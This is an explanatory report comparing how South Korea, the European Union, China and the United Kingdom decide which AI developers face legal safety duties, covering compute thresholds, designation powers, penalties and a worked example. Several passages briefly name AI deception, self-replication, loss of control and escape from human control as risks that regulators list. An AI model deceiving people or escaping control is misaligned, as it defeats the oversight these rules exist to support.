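The triggers for legal duties on AI developers differ between countries. South Korea and the European Union both start from training compute, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. China's rules depend on whether a service is open to the public and could influence opinion. The United Kingdom has no statutory trigger and tests models with their developers' consent.

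### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing presidential decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 of the Act places a safety duty on companies whose AI systems took a great deal of computing to train. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Biden's order, and adds two conditions. According to a law firm's guide, Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights. According to a Korean news report, 김's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026), a system must meet all three conditions, and the third also covers danger to life and physical safety.

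An entry in the Digital Policy Alert database, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, contradicts this. According to the entry, the decree signed on 21 January omits the safety provisions announced during drafting. The entry is probably mistaken or incomplete, because Shin & Kim cite the safety provision as Article 24 of the decree, and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes much the same conditions.

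A model must reach the Korean compute figure to fall under the safety duty, but reaching it is not enough. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations might still be exempt if it only composes music. The "cutting-edge" condition is harder to apply because today's leading model will be ordinary in two years, and it is unclear whether the duty then lapses.

Few models are likely to meet all three conditions. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model had reached the compute threshold, though the government expected some would. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 suggests that at least one already had, but the ministry largely depends on developers to report the actual figure.

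A company that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It sends the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Article 32 does not require the minister's approval before the company releases the model.

The penalties are small. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for ignoring the order. The minister could use this power to interrupt a service whose developer breaks the law, but it provides no clear way to stop a dangerous model whose developer has done the required assessments. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, so it will generally not investigate or fine anyone before late January 2027. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such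 as deaths or human-rights violations.

The Act regulates ordinary uses of AI through a separate category, "high-impact AI", which has no compute threshold. The category covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, drinking water, nuclear power, transport, hiring and lending. A company that offers such a system must manage its risks, protect users, keep people in charge of it and retain records for five years. A company can therefore have more duties in Korea for a small model that screens job applicants than for a much larger one that writes software.

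Companies decide for themselves whether their products are high-impact, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. By September 2026 the ministry had received only a dozen or so requests, according to the 서울신문 report *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). It is revising its guidelines on the high-impact category and aims to finish in January 2027.

The hiring provision protects applicants from a bad system but does not respond to falling employment across an occupation. The Act's contents, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), also list an article on policy measures for AI data centres, but it is in a chapter on developing the industry rather than the one on safety.

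South Korea's government can change the compute figure by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. It amended the decree in July 2026. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) mentions changes to public procurement, support for start-ups and help for vulnerable groups, but none to the safety threshold. Replacing compute with a capability threshold would probably need a new statute, because Article 32 of the Basic AI Act makes training compute the basis of the duty.

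Some legislators want to go further. A bill introduced on 3 August by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. This would resemble the European power to designate a model below the compute threshold. Another bill would extend the high-impact category to systems that assign work or manage staff. Members proposed nine amendments, including these two, in about six weeks.

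The executive is also preparing, outside the Act, for more capable systems. In November its national AI strategy committee set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to identify ten tasks for the government's action plan, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. A second task force will prepare for simultaneous failures at AI data centres. The committee also wants separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act does not cover.

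### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Its strictest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on one model. Article 51 of the Act places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

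A developer can contest the presumption, which is the main difference from the 10²⁶ figure in Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk, and poor benchmark results might support this. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

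The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this power as a complement to the compute threshold for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. It could cover small, distilled models that a compute count misses, if the Commission or the panel identifies them.

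Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark scores, autonomy, the tools it can use, and the number of people and businesses that use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so adoption can count as well as ability. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but Article 52 requires it to give new and detailed reasons.

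Counting rules matter more in Europe because the threshold is lower and, by Epoch AI's count, far more models exceed it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, most computing that contributes to a model's abilities counts toward the threshold, including computing used to generate private synthetic data for training. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for training and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate the data, neither figure reaches the threshold alone, but the developer must notify the Commission because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵.

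Once a model is in the category, its developer must test it, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail and names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

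Those duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million, a far stronger incentive to comply than Korea's 30 million won.

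Enforcement will still take time. The Commission must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before fining it, and four months is a short time for a dispute over how to test a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Grok-3, released in February 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission can change the compute threshold or update the criteria for designation through a delegated act, without a new law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. This process is slower than an order signed by a minister but much quicker than amending the AI Act.

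The same Act also covers jobs and infrastructure, but there the trigger is how a system is used. Software that selects job applicants or monitors workers can count as "high-risk", as can a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The duties for these uses follow a separate, later timetable. Developers of general-purpose models must document known or estimated energy consumption, but no level of consumption triggers a safety duty.

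### China

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Its interim measures of August 2023 exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to people in mainland China. A start-up with a modest public chatbot would therefore have several duties under these measures that would not apply to a laboratory training a very powerful model for its own research.

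The heavier duties apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Rules from 2018 define these as forums, chat groups, live streaming and similar services, and any other online service that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people to act. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and officials have applied it broadly to public chatbots.

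A provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The algorithm-filing rules allow providers to file up to ten working days after launch, but the regulator's separate process for generative AI usually comes before a public release. A provider that cannot complete that process may therefore have no lawful way to launch. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

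The assessment focuses on a model's answers. Under technical requirements published in February 2024, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. Testers separately check whether the model refuses dangerous questions without refusing too many harmless ones.

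A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking, which is harder for Chinese regulators to measure than a chatbot's political caution. The 2024 requirements list deception, self-replication and the use of AI to write malware or make weapons as risks that providers should pay attention to, but set no pass mark for any of them.

China also has rules, in effect since 15 July 2026, on human-like AI services, which imitate a person's character and form an emotional relationship with the user. The December 2025 draft proposed a security assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds measure reach, which makes sense for a companion that might encourage dependence or self-harm, but a more capable model with 500 users would not meet either of them.

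The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued under the regulator's guidance in September 2025, comes closer to a capability scale. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and it discusses AI escaping human control. The framework could lead to a capability threshold, but it is not binding and does not attach a test score or a compute figure to each grade.

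The internet regulator and other ministries can change these triggers by issuing new rules, without going through the national legislature. They can also suspend a service after a serious violation and ask other authorities to block a foreign service that breaks the rules. This gives the executive more power over public access than the American, Korean or British governments have, though not necessarily more control over training.

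China's generative AI measures do not cover job losses or electricity use, but the 2022 rules that created the algorithm filing system require platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest. Critical infrastructure comes mainly under the country's cybersecurity law and separate regulations.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no threshold for computing or hacking skill above which developers must submit a model to the government. The AI Security Institute chooses what to examine and relies on agreements with companies. It is part of the science and technology department and began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, continuing work started by a task force. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

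This arrangement lets the institute adjust its work to new evidence without an amendment to a regulation. It can examine a small model with surprising abilities, retest a large one after an update, or move staff from biology to cyber within weeks.

A developer can refuse the institute access, provide it too late or ignore the findings, and the institute has no power to delay a release. Its access to American models also depends partly on the US government. A statutory right to test models before they enter the British market would help, although a company could respond by delaying their release there.

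In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, the government promised legislation and said it would seek to place requirements on those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". By September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. A bill could put the institute on a statutory footing without a compute threshold, for instance by requiring named companies to give it access, but ministers would still have to decide how to choose the companies.

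Australia has started to move away from a voluntary approach. 김 reports that the Australian government announced plans in November 2026 for compulsory independent evaluations, incident reporting and a new regulator. The government published the plans alongside a review that followed the incident involving OpenAI's agents. It has not decided which companies the law will cover or when the law will start, so the plan does not yet offer Britain a trigger to copy.

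Under other British laws, ministers can block the sale of an AI company on national-security grounds, and regulators can act against a service that misuses personal data or breaks online-safety law. None of these powers depends on a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. Employment, energy and infrastructure policy also have separate rules and institutions. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, for example, but that status concerns keeping them running, not testing the models inside them.

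### One model in four places

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with strong cyber skills, then offers it to the public as a chatbot in all four jurisdictions.

South Korea's Article 32 safety duty does not apply to the model, whatever its hacking skill, because the model was trained with a fifth of the compute that triggers the duty. The developer must still tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label the model's output. If a power company builds the model into a system that could endanger the electricity supply, the duties for high-impact AI may apply to that system.

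The model's training compute is twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the developer settles its training plan on 1 March and knows that the run will cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps before training begins. The developer could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but strong cyber skills would make that claim very hard to believe. The developer must test the model and reduce the risk of cyberattack, and the Commission could restrict the model if those measures proved inadequate.

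In China, the public launch brings the service under the filing rules. Officials would check whether its answers and training data meet Chinese requirements, and could keep it off the market for reasons unrelated to hacking. In the UK, the developer can invite the AI Security Institute to test the model's cyber capabilities, but can release it without that testing.

If the developer distils the model into a smaller one that keeps the same skills but takes only 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the Korean and British positions stay the same, and so does China's if the new model is also public. The European presumption no longer applies, but the Commission could still designate the smaller model based on its abilities. Of the four, only the EU has a legal way to impose a duty on the developer of a model below the compute threshold because of evidence that the model has a dangerous skill.

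| | South Korea | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | 10²⁶ operations, cutting-edge technology and a serious potential impact, all together | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | None in statute; testing by agreement |
| Who can change it | The government, by decree | The Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or member states | The internet regulator and other ministries | Parliament would have to create one |
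| Can the government stop a model? | It can order a company to stop a violation | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it | Yes, by refusing a filing or suspending the service | Not for its capability alone |
| Jobs | Hiring systems, as a high-impact use | Hiring and management systems, as a high-risk use | Platform workers' pay and rest, in the algorithm rules | Separate policy |
| Energy and critical infrastructure | Energy, water and nuclear uses; support for data centres | Safety components in essential services; records of models' energy use | Mainly separate laws | Separate policy |
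| Public model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and strong cyber skills | No Article 32 safety duty; notice and labelling apply | Presumed systemic risk; notification, testing and risk reduction | Security assessment and filing | Voluntary testing |
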